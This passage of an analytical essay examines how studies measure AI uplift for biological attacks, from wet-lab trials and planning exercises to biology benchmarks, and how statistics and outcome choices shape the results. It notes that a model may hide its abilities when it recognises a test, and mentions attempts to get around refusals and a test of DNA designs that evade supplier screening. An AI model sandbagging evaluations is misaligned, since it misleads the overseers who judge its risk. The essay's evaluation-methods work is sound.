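The primary result depends on nine people. If one more person with AI had finished, and one fewer without it, the ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. Active Site warns that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had expected far more people to finish, 27% with AI and 12% without.

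The AI group had a higher success rate on most of the individual tasks. Besides cell culture, it did better at virus production (18% against 12%) and at two tasks outside the core sequence: a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid (82% against 78%) and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample (10% against 7%). It did slightly worse only in molecular cloning (16% against 18%).

People who succeeded at one core task were more likely to succeed at the others, so we can't multiply the ratios for the three tasks to estimate how much AI raised the chance of finishing the sequence. The product is about 1.6, which suggests a large increase. But if success at each task were independent, we would expect about one finisher without AI, and there were five. Some people were good at laboratory work and succeeded at everything.

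A small change in who was counted made the cell culture result statistically significant. In the full comparison, which counts anyone who dropped out as a failure, P was 0.059, just above the 0.05 threshold. Excluding the 25 people who missed too many sessions lowered it to 0.025. Those 25 included two successes from each group and 21 failures, so the result became significant without any additional successes.

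Comparing everyone in each group, including dropouts, is safer than comparing only regular attenders. Participants knew which group they were in when they decided whether to keep coming, and AI could have encouraged some people and frustrated others. It is reassuring that each group ended up with 64 regular attenders, but they may not have been the same sorts of people. Counting the dropouts also makes sense because an attacker who gives up has failed.

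Neither P value is corrected for the number of outcomes. The trial had four secondary outcomes, one for each task after the warm-up. If AI had no effect on any of them, four independent tests would still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one P value below 0.05. Hong and colleagues decided against a correction because each task involves a distinct skill. That choice is defensible, but the lack of correction is another reason not to rely heavily on the P value of 0.025.

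### Getting further without finishing

The researchers had also registered a milestone for each task, an intermediate result they would record even if the participant never finished. In molecular cloning, for instance, the milestone was making one acceptable product instead of two perfect ones. More participants with AI than without it reached the milestone in cell culture, cloning and RNA measurement, while the groups were nearly equal in virus production. None of these differences was significant.

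Most milestones came late in a task, so somebody who made a good start and then got stuck looked the same as somebody who never began. Hong and colleagues therefore split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps, beginning with whether a person had started the task. The AI group was ahead at every step except the last one in cloning. In its own summary, Active Site reports that the AI group was ahead at 16 of 17 steps, and 17 matches the number of steps in the three core tasks alone.

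The score of 21 out of 22 in AI's favour is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. If each step were a separate coin toss, a score at least that high would happen about once in 180,000 trials. But anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four, so a group in which more people get started will tend to stay ahead for a while even if AI gives no further help.

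The researchers dealt with this by counting only the furthest step each person reached in a task. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This is decent evidence of a benefit, but much weaker than the figure of one in 180,000 would suggest.

Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further, even without finishing, may be more likely to succeed eventually. This is plausible, particularly for an attacker with more than eight weeks. But if a later step is the bottleneck, the extra progress may never lead to more successes. The cloning results fit this pattern somewhat, because the AI group led until the final step and then fell behind.

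### Counting time for people who never finish

Timing only the people who finish, as RAND's hacking trial did, can hide a speedup. Active Site's trial avoided this by using restricted mean survival time, which is the average time participants took to succeed within a fixed period. Anyone who had not succeeded by the end counts as having taken the whole period.

In the earlier example of five hypothetical novice hackers with an eight-hour limit, those who finished took five hours on average, with or without AI. Counting eight hours for everyone who didn't finish raises the averages to 6.8 hours without AI and 5.6 hours with it, a saving of 1.2 hours.

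The cell culture period lasted 53 days. People who left the trial early were counted only until they left, and the method assumes that they would otherwise have done about as well as those who stayed. The average time was 39.3 days without AI and 33.3 days with it. The 95% interval for the difference ran from about 1 to 11 days.

The six-day figure combines people who would have succeeded anyway, but did so sooner with AI, with people who succeeded only because they had AI, so it does not mean that a typical participant saved six days. A person who went from never succeeding to succeeding on day 40 would contribute 13 days to the total. The novices also worked on several tasks at once, so they might have finished cell culture sooner partly because they put off something else.

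The difference between the medians is larger. Half of the AI group had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, and half of the control group by day 45. A press release could correctly say that AI saved either six days or 14 days.

For the whole core sequence, the AI group averaged 0.1 days longer on this measure. Only nine people finished, and the other 144 were counted at or near the maximum time, so the finishers could hardly change the average. Changing the outcome from completion to time therefore did not avoid the floor effect.

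### Choosing the outcome after seeing the results

A writer could use real data from this trial to suggest that AI is dangerous, by quoting only the cell culture result for regular attenders, or that it is harmless, by quoting only the four finishers against five.

Researchers register a primary outcome before a trial so that they can't choose one after seeing the results. When a study measures many outcomes, chance affects each of them, and the one that looks best afterwards has usually benefited from chance more than most. Presenting that outcome as the main result therefore usually exaggerates the effect. Choosing the least alarming result afterwards would be just as wrong.

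Reporting only the primary outcome would be as misleading as reporting only the outcome one prefers. It reduces eight weeks of work by 153 people to nine successes and discards nearly everything the other 144 did. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author's post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and few groups will be able to repeat it. It makes sense to report the primary result and its interval first, then the other outcomes, noting when the researchers chose each one.

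Hong and colleagues changed two of their rules along the way. They lowered the amount of virus that counted as a success, since the materials they had supplied made the original target unrealistic, and they replaced their planned significance test because it doesn't work well with so few finishers. Neither change is much cause for concern, because they made both before they knew who had been in which group and so couldn't steer the result.

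The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing the results, because so few people had succeeded at the harder tasks. It uses a hierarchical model, which estimates AI's effect on each task but pulls the estimates towards one another. If AI seems to help with four tasks and to hurt slightly with a fifth, the model attributes part of the bad result to chance. It also allows for some people being better at laboratory work than others. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with an 86% probability that the effect was positive.

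The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for the core sequence, although the raw count gives 0.79. Both use the same nine finishers, but the model also uses results from the other tasks, on the assumption that AI's effects on the tasks are related. That assumption is reasonable for a set of basic laboratory skills, but it would be a mistake if something particular had gone wrong in one of them, such as bad advice about cloning.

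I think AI probably gave these novices a modest advantage in getting started and in growing cells, and that its effect on finishing the sequence is still unknown.

Even the primary outcome is a proxy for whether novices could start an outbreak. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any AI safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. Active Site measured whether novices could do the component tasks when staff supplied the equipment and materials. Participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying their own products from one to the next. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about the gap between doing these tasks and starting an outbreak. The forecasters thought that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of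 a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

### What the novices thought of AI

Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. An evaluator who relied on surveys could have reached opposite conclusions about whether AI helped, depending on which group answered.

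Neither group could easily judge how much AI helped. The people with AI couldn't know how they would have done without it, and the others were guessing about a tool they weren't using. The AI group's disappointment is also surprising given its better results in cell culture. Perhaps its members remembered the AI's wrong answers more clearly than the time it had saved them.

Opinions are more useful for explaining a result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may teach sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text does. They also found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The co-author writing for METR notes that a trial like this measures both the model and its users' skill with it, so it may understate what practised users could achieve. He adds that nobody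 yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate AI's real-world effects.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

AI did worst on the molecular cloning task. The novices may have had good instructions but lacked the manual skill to follow them, or the instructions may have been wrong.

The explanation matters because a lack of manual skill would be a lasting obstacle, whereas a better model could correct the wrong advice within months. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying too heavily on tacit knowledge as an obstacle. Tacit knowledge is the know-how that people pick up through practice and can't easily get from a text, and biosecurity experts often take comfort in it.

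The trial's original records seemed to support the comforting view. Before doing any cloning, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. According to the records, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so it looked as if most had known what to do but failed at the lab work.

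Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA that included the correct ones, which the original coding counted as correct. They then used the participants' notebooks to establish what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong pieces, and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong method.

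| People with AI who requested materials (60) | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Made a choice that could not work | 4 | 31 |
| Made a workable choice but failed later | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

Under the original coding, 44 of the 48 failures came after a correct choice, which suggested that manual skill was the bottleneck. But one intermediate outcome had recorded what people asked for instead of what they used. After recoding, only 17 of the failures came after a correct choice, so the original coding had attributed most of the failures to the wrong cause.

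The chat transcripts suggest that some of the errors came from the models. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. People with AI sent their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but did not get to a correct request any sooner. The reanalysis suggests that the incorrect advice did more harm than the original coding implied.

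Still, 41% is probably too high a success rate to apply to all 60 people. The 29 who made a workable choice may have been more careful than the 31 who didn't, and some of the 31 would have failed at the bench even with a workable choice. If all 60 had made a workable choice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group. Many of those 25 would then have failed at virus production, which only 14 people with AI managed.

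The recoding also doesn't change the measured uplift, because 12 people with AI and 14 without it succeeded at cloning however we classify the failures. The recoded numbers cover only the AI group, and novices searching the internet could have made wrong choices just as often. Reading the control group's notebooks in the same way would show whether AI made wrong choices more common or merely failed to prevent them.

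Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that the models handle badly written questions better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. But the models are still unreliable at cloning in general. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) reports that on a set of harder design problems, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable plan only 27% of the time. Its other plans usually missed a check that an experienced biologist would make. Only a new trial with current models can show how much the better advice helps a novice.

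### Ten people at Los Alamos

In a much smaller study, the result also depended on the choice of outcome. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Over three days they tried to get bacteria to make a harmless protein, and anyone who failed could try again.

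| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The success rate was three times as high with AI by the first measure and a third higher by the second. In each group, one person who completed all three days had not made the protein, so finishing the procedure was an imperfect proxy for making it. With five people in a group, any of these differences could easily be due to chance. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

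One lesson Romero-Severson and colleagues draw for larger studies is to divide the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Active Site's trial did this only in part, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. The AI group's success rate in virus production was 1.54 times the control group's. Among people who had passed cell culture, the rates were 26% in the AI group and 21% in the control group, a ratio of 1.23. About half of AI's apparent advantage in virus production therefore came from more people passing cell culture. Letting everybody try virus production would have measured AI's help with that task more directly.

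They also want researchers to treat participants' behaviour as an outcome as important as success. While preparing the study, they watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers who used o1 complained that reading its long answers slowed their work. A pass or fail mark would have recorded neither problem. The reanalysis of Active Site's trial supports this advice, because it relied on notebooks that participants had kept and chats that the researchers had saved, and would have been impossible without them.

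Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that formal significance testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. That claim seems too strong to me.

A developer can learn what a model gets wrong from notes about errors such as imaginary red buttons. A government deciding whether to restrict that model also needs to know how many more novices would succeed with it, which requires comparing groups large enough to give a reliable result.

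## Do better plans and test answers show biological uplift?

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so much of the evidence about AI and biological weapons comes from written tasks. Researchers ask people to draft a plan or answer test questions, with or without AI, and score the results. These scores are proxy outcomes, which matter only if whatever raises the score also makes a real attack more likely to succeed.

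Medical researchers have the same problem. A trial of a heart drug may take years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. They call this proxy a surrogate endpoint.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them in the hope of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial first checked that the drugs suppressed patients' extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they improved the surrogate outcome, the number of extra beats.

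Extra heartbeats did predict death, but the drugs also triggered fatal heart rhythms. A surrogate can therefore be closely linked to the outcome and still lead to the wrong conclusion about a treatment. It is reliable only if the treatment affects the outcome mainly through the surrogate.

For a written plan, the link to the outcome looks like this:

chance of success = chance that the plan is workable × chance of carrying out a workable plan

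Suppose 10% of people write a workable plan without AI and 20% write one with it, and 5% of those with a workable plan can carry it out. AI then doubles the chance of success, from 0.5% to 1%. But the people who needed AI to write a workable plan may be worse in the laboratory. If only 2.5% of the AI group's workable plans succeed, the chance of success is 0.5% with or without AI. If AI instead helps with the laboratory work too, so that 10% of the group's workable plans succeed, the chance of success rises to 2%, and the plans alone understate the uplift.

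The score also has to reflect whether the plan would work. A plan with nine good parts and one fatal mistake might get 90% of the marks but have no chance of working.

### Two early planning studies

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, described one of the first controlled studies of AI and attack planning, which they ran for RAND with models from the summer of 2023. Fifteen teams of researchers played attackers and wrote plans, each person working up to 80 hours over seven weeks. The main comparison covered 12 teams, three in each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model.

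Experts in biology and security rated each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale. RAND combined the biological and operational ratings by multiplying them and taking the square root, because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan rated 3 on both gets a combined score of 3, while one rated 5 and 1 gets only 2.2.

The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and those without it averaged 3.52, a difference that was far from significant (P = 0.64). The combined score may have masked a mixed effect, since the AI teams scored 0.75 points lower on biology and 0.31 higher on operations. Both differences could be due to chance, but a model that helped with operations and gave bad advice on biology could produce the same overall result as a model that had no effect. Mouton and colleagues want finer scoring, partly because two plans can get the same biology score for very different reasons.

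Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had the AI. The highest score, 5.24, went to an extra team with a lot of experience of language models but little of biology or operations. This team relied mainly on academic papers, not on the model. It also skipped the experts' group discussion, which lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or AI came last and third from last, even though they also had a model. Because teams differed so much, the exercise could reliably detect only changes of about one point or more.

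One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to ordinary search. These refusals may have hidden some of the uplift, as in RAND's later hacking trial.

The low scores in every group are more informative than the P value. The experts rated no plan as satisfactory, which is decent evidence that these 2023 models did not enable such teams to write a workable one, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help at all. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

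OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of individuals rather than teams. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Each participant completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

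Accuracy measured whether an answer included all the key steps. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI judged neither gain statistically significant, but that judgment depends on its correction for testing many outcomes.

The experts' larger gain doesn't show that experts benefit more from AI. They had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

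How much a 0.88-point gain matters in practice depends on where it falls on the scale. A rise from 3 to 3.88 would leave an attacker far from a complete answer, while a rise from 7.5 to 8.38 would cross 8, OpenAI's threshold for concern. On almost every task, more people reached that threshold with GPT-4 than without it, though again the differences weren't statistically significant.

OpenAI tried to make the accuracy score reflect real success. If a participant missed an early step, the graders gave no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it, so a procedure that would fail at the start couldn't get a high score. But if GPT-4 taught a participant nine of ten steps and left out the second, the participant might get credit for only one step, even though a real attacker who noticed the gap could fill it and then use the other eight.

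The participants' completeness scores also rose, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. This may partly reflect how chatbots write. OpenAI notes that models produce long, detailed answers, while people using a search engine often don't write down everything they find. A scoring system that counts details can therefore exaggerate how much AI users have learned.

Each task involved a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers to make a weapon. As a result, participants didn't have to make the five stages fit together, which is part of what makes a real plan difficult. OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. Because biological attacks are still rare, it concluded that laboratory access and expertise were more likely than information to be the bottleneck. If that is right, better answers to written tasks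 may not bring an attack much closer.

Walsh (2024) argued soon afterwards that nobody should treat either study's findings as conclusive. That was fair, and both studies are now badly out of date.

### Higher scores with newer models

Later trials found much larger gains in written plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a series of trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

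People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. Results like these led Anthropic to release Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution. The company said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons.

A score 2.53 times as high doesn't make an attack 2.53 times as likely to succeed. Suppose the average plan scores 24 out of 100 without AI and 60 with it, but only plans above 90 would work. The average is 2.5 times as high with AI, but there may be no workable plans in either group. If a plan needed only 50 points to work, the same increase could take most people from failure to success. Anthropic itself calls these trials "imperfect proxies". Its small laboratory pilot in 2024 found no evidence of uplift, though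 the tasks were so basic that people without AI also did well.

Anthropic's next trials used people with more training. Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus, according to its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report that a developer publishes with a new model). Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point scale and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

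The 12 people with Mythos Preview earned an average of about 64% of the points, compared with about 37% for the six people who had only the internet, a statistically significant difference. But none of the protocols was complete. Those written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, and the best had two. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. It also warned that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

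Small groups make comparisons between models unreliable. Participants with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while an earlier group with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Each group had only ten people, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, so the difference may not mean that the newer model gave worse advice.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its next model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. Its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 in September added a different kind of planning exercise, in which five teams planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team combined PhD-level biology with expertise in language models. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists.

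The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This suggests that the model made up for much of the generalists' missing expertise. However, every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the gap would have been without it. Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have done the task without the model, but people are poor judges of what they could have done alone.

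The biologists who tried to use Mythos 5.1 for harmful purposes gave it a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, which indicates that it saved experts meaningful time. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the chemical and biological results, agrees that the model probably can't replace world-leading specialists. But it criticises Anthropic for relying so heavily on the subjective ratings of a few people, only three of whom assessed the chemical risks.

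### Novices on biology tests

Test questions have answer keys, so their scores depend less on graders' opinions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and computer-based tasks from eight sets related to biosecurity. The study was a joint project of SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI. Some novices could use several leading AI models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The rest had the internet without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

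Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But after statistical adjustment, average accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is only about 3.5 times higher. The figures differ because 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds, which compare right answers with wrong ones. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%.

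Results for four of the tasks show how much the gain varied:

| Task | Average score without AI | Average score with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (solving problems with laboratory procedures) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (practical work with pathogens) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A coding task about DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology (a design task with several stages) | 58.2% | 53.4% |

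Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight sets on which AI did not help. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed AI to find it. This probably removed one of the main ways AI could have helped. If AI mostly helps people find the right source, a study that gives them the source will show little uplift. Some models also refused requests, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

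The scoring method can also change how large the effect appears. On several of the tests, participants had to identify every correct statement in a list to get the mark for a question. If a question lists five statements and a novice judges each correctly 60% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is about 8%. If AI raises accuracy on each statement to 75%, a 25% improvement, that chance triples to about 24%. All-or-nothing scoring may be a good model of a laboratory procedure in which every step must be right, but it would exaggerate the benefit if an attacker could correct mistakes one at a time. Zhang and colleagues also scored these tests with partial credit, and the AI group was still ahead.

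Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts without AI averaged 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The comparison shows that novices with AI can beat experts who have much less time. Giving experts the same amount of time would show whether AI had raised novices to expert level.

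On most of the tests, the best model working alone did better than novices using AI. In molecular biology, AI alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more tended to do better. Novices who overrule a correct answer lose some of the help the model could have given them, so a study of today's users may understate what people will achieve once they learn to use AI.

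The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with AI scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model was particularly useful on this test. But a few participants had found some of the exam's questions posted online, which may also have helped.

The overall result is strong evidence that AI helps novices answer difficult biology questions, though most of the written questions were given to only ten people. Each of them alternated between working with and without AI, which controls well for differences in ability, but ten people are still a small sample.

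The gain in test scores is much weaker evidence about laboratory work. Active Site gave its novices models of roughly the same generation and found no significant difference in how many completed its core tasks. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but a large gain in test scores doesn't guarantee an equally large gain in the laboratory.

Novices' overconfidence may be part of the reason. When participants said they were 100% sure, they scored only about 45% with AI and 35% without it. A confident mistake that loses one mark on a test could waste weeks of work in a laboratory.

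### Mistakes that an attacker could fix

A plan with a fatal error rightly scores badly, because it would fail if somebody followed it exactly. But real attackers can run a procedure, see it fail and try to work out why.

The 18 critical failures in Anthropic's virology trial can be used to estimate how much this matters. Participants with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures and those with Mythos Preview 4.3. Assume that each possible failure occurs independently and is equally likely. The chance that a protocol has none left is then:

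chance of no critical failures = (1 − average failures remaining ÷ 18)^18

The result depends heavily on how many failures the attacker can find and fix:

| Share of critical failures the attacker fixes | Chance of none remaining, starting from 6.6 | Chance of none remaining, starting from 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Half | 2.6% | 10% |
| Three quarters | 18% | 33% |

If attackers can't fix anything, nearly every protocol fails, so both models look almost useless. The better model raises the chance of a sound protocol by 15 percentage points if attackers can fix three quarters of the failures. A grader who recorded only that no participant produced a complete protocol would miss this difference.

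The calculation is rough because some people make many more mistakes than others, and some mistakes are much harder to find. An attacker may not know which step failed, and each attempt takes time and materials. When experts tested Mythos 5.1, the users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward. An expert might therefore need to fix very little in a protocol that a novice could never get to work.

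Researchers could measure whether AI helps people repair flawed plans by giving participants a second round. They would tell each person what had gone wrong, as someone might learn from a failed experiment, and record how many could repair the plan with and without AI. A single score at the end of 16 hours can't distinguish a plan that needs one obvious correction from one its author could never fix.

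Automatic scoring can make errors in both directions. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past DNA suppliers' safety checks. The scoring program may reject some valid approaches and pass designs that wouldn't work in a living cell. Anthropic doubts that the results are a meaningful proxy for whether the designs would work. Running the test more times would make the average score more precise but wouldn't fix this problem.

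### What a cheap test can rule out

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends tests of this kind, usually called evaluations or benchmarks, while accepting most of the criticisms. It ranks them as evidence above theoretical arguments and below laboratory trials. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs much less. A laboratory trial large enough to be informative costs millions, and researchers can't repeat one for every new model. SecureBio compares benchmarks to the cell experiments that help drug researchers decide what to test in people.

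SecureBio also argues that benchmarks can rule out a danger. A model that clearly lacks knowledge an attacker would need probably can't supply it. A high score is harder to interpret, because an attacker may still fail for other reasons.

Suppose half of all models could give an attacker real help, and a benchmark passes 95% of those models and 60% of the others. Passing then raises the chance that a model could really help from 50% to only 61%, while failing lowers it to 11%, so a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass.

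That advantage depends on the test drawing out the model's full ability. SecureBio warns that evaluators can underestimate a model by giving it poor instructions or too few tools, and that a model may hide its abilities if it recognises a test. If only 80% of the dangerous models in the example passed, a failing model would still have a 33% chance of being dangerous. SecureBio stresses that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would do far more harm than wrongly suspecting a safe one.

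Benchmarks also become less useful for ruling out danger as models improve. The Virology Capabilities Test has questions that people shouldn't be able to answer by searching the internet, and expert virologists average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. The test can no longer rule out danger from models this capable, and by itself it can't show how dangerous they are. Harder tests can replace it for a while, such as the cloning problems that GPT-6 Astra still fails most of the time.

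SecureBio proposes making high scores more informative by looking for "correlates of uplift", test results that predict how much a model helps people in the laboratory. Vaccine researchers similarly use antibody levels to estimate protection. If participants in a laboratory trial failed because a model gave them bad advice about one technique, researchers could write test questions about that technique and see whether newer models still get them wrong.

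This would make benchmarks much more useful, but once a model stops giving one piece of bad advice, its users may only run into the next obstacle. Researchers would need to check, across several models, that people using higher-scoring models also succeed more often in the laboratory. SecureBio considers Active Site's trial the only one so far that is large enough to count. One trial is too few to establish the relationship, particularly since its participants could switch freely between several models.

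## Which attackers should a study measure?

In Active Site's laboratory trial, 81% of the participants were undergraduates. Paskov and colleagues found that uplift researchers mostly recruit people they can easily reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations. The people who would attempt an attack may be different, in which case a study's average can be a poor guide to how much AI would help them.

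Suppose 100 people attempt a task, and 95 of them would fail with or without AI. The other five already have some relevant skill, and AI raises their chance of success from 10% to 60%. The average success rate rises by only 2.5 percentage points, from 0.5% to 3%, although the five skilled people are now six times as likely to succeed.

A trial with 100 such people in each group would probably miss this, because we would expect only about three successes with AI and one or none without it. Even three successes against none would not be statistically significant. If AI made no difference, all three would still fall in the AI group about 12% of the time. A trial that recruited only capable people could be much smaller. With 20 in each group, we would expect 12 successes with AI and two without, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 1,000 trials.

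The risk depends on how many attackers resemble the capable five:

average uplift among attackers = share of attackers who are capable × uplift for capable people

If 5% of attackers are capable, the average uplift is 2.5 percentage points, as in the trial, but if half are capable, it is 25 points. Capable people could easily be more common among attackers than among volunteers, because people with relevant training have more reason to think an attack might work.

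The few capable attackers could also be people who are unusually good at using AI, and if so, there will be more of them in a few years. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well users perform "right now" with how well they would perform after years of practice.

Researchers need to choose the characteristics that define the capable group in advance. If they instead pick out whoever succeeded with AI, those people will look capable even if AI did nothing. Hong and colleagues chose characteristics in advance when they tested whether AI's effect on cell culture depended on people's reasoning ability, biology experience or experience with language models. None of these made a significant difference to the effect.

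That result is weaker than it sounds, because the trial would probably have missed it if AI had helped one half of the sample by 25 percentage points more than the other. AI's overall effect on cell culture was 13.5 points, with a margin of error of about 15, and comparing the effects in two halves of the sample doubles that margin to about 30. The trial also had few experienced participants to compare, since 84% scored ten or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience.

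### Novices or experts?

The main argument for studying experts is that they should be able to exploit a new model ability before novices can, because they know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. If so, a company that waited for novices to succeed before tightening safeguards could release several generations of models that already helped experts. Some past attackers also had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

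The case for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill millions of people if given the chance. That makes 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 Americans with biology PhDs, which means there is roughly a one in five chance that even one such expert exists.

With 1,500 times as many novices as experts, a tiny uplift for each novice can add as many successful attacks as a large uplift for each expert. If AI raised the experts' chance of success by 15 percentage points, it would add 0.03 successful attacks. Raising the novices' chance by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, would add the same number. No trial of a practical size could detect such a small change, so a null result for novices doesn't refute the argument that they matter because there are so many of them.

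But the 1,500 depends on guesses about intent and persistence. Here is how it changes under some other invented assumptions:

| Assumption | Novices who seriously try | Experts who seriously try | How much larger expert uplift must be to add as many attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million of each, and all persist | 300 | 0.2 | 1,500 times |
| Experts are ten times as likely to intend harm | 300 | 2 | 150 times |
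| 1% of novices and 50% of experts persist | 3 | 0.1 | 30 times |
| Both of these changes | 3 | 1 | 3 times |

Success rates without AI also matter, because an expert who nearly always succeeds has little to gain, while one who is stuck on a single step could gain a lot. If novices can't complete the whole task even with AI, their uplift is zero and it doesn't matter how many of them there are. An expert's attack might also do more damage, which would lower the figures in the last column further.

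Experts don't always benefit from AI first. In RAND's hacking trial, AI seemed to help novices more than technical participants on the easiest attack chain. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to depend on malicious code from better programmers, but Claude Code can write and run it on demand. When an agent does nearly all the work, novices may benefit as soon as experts do.

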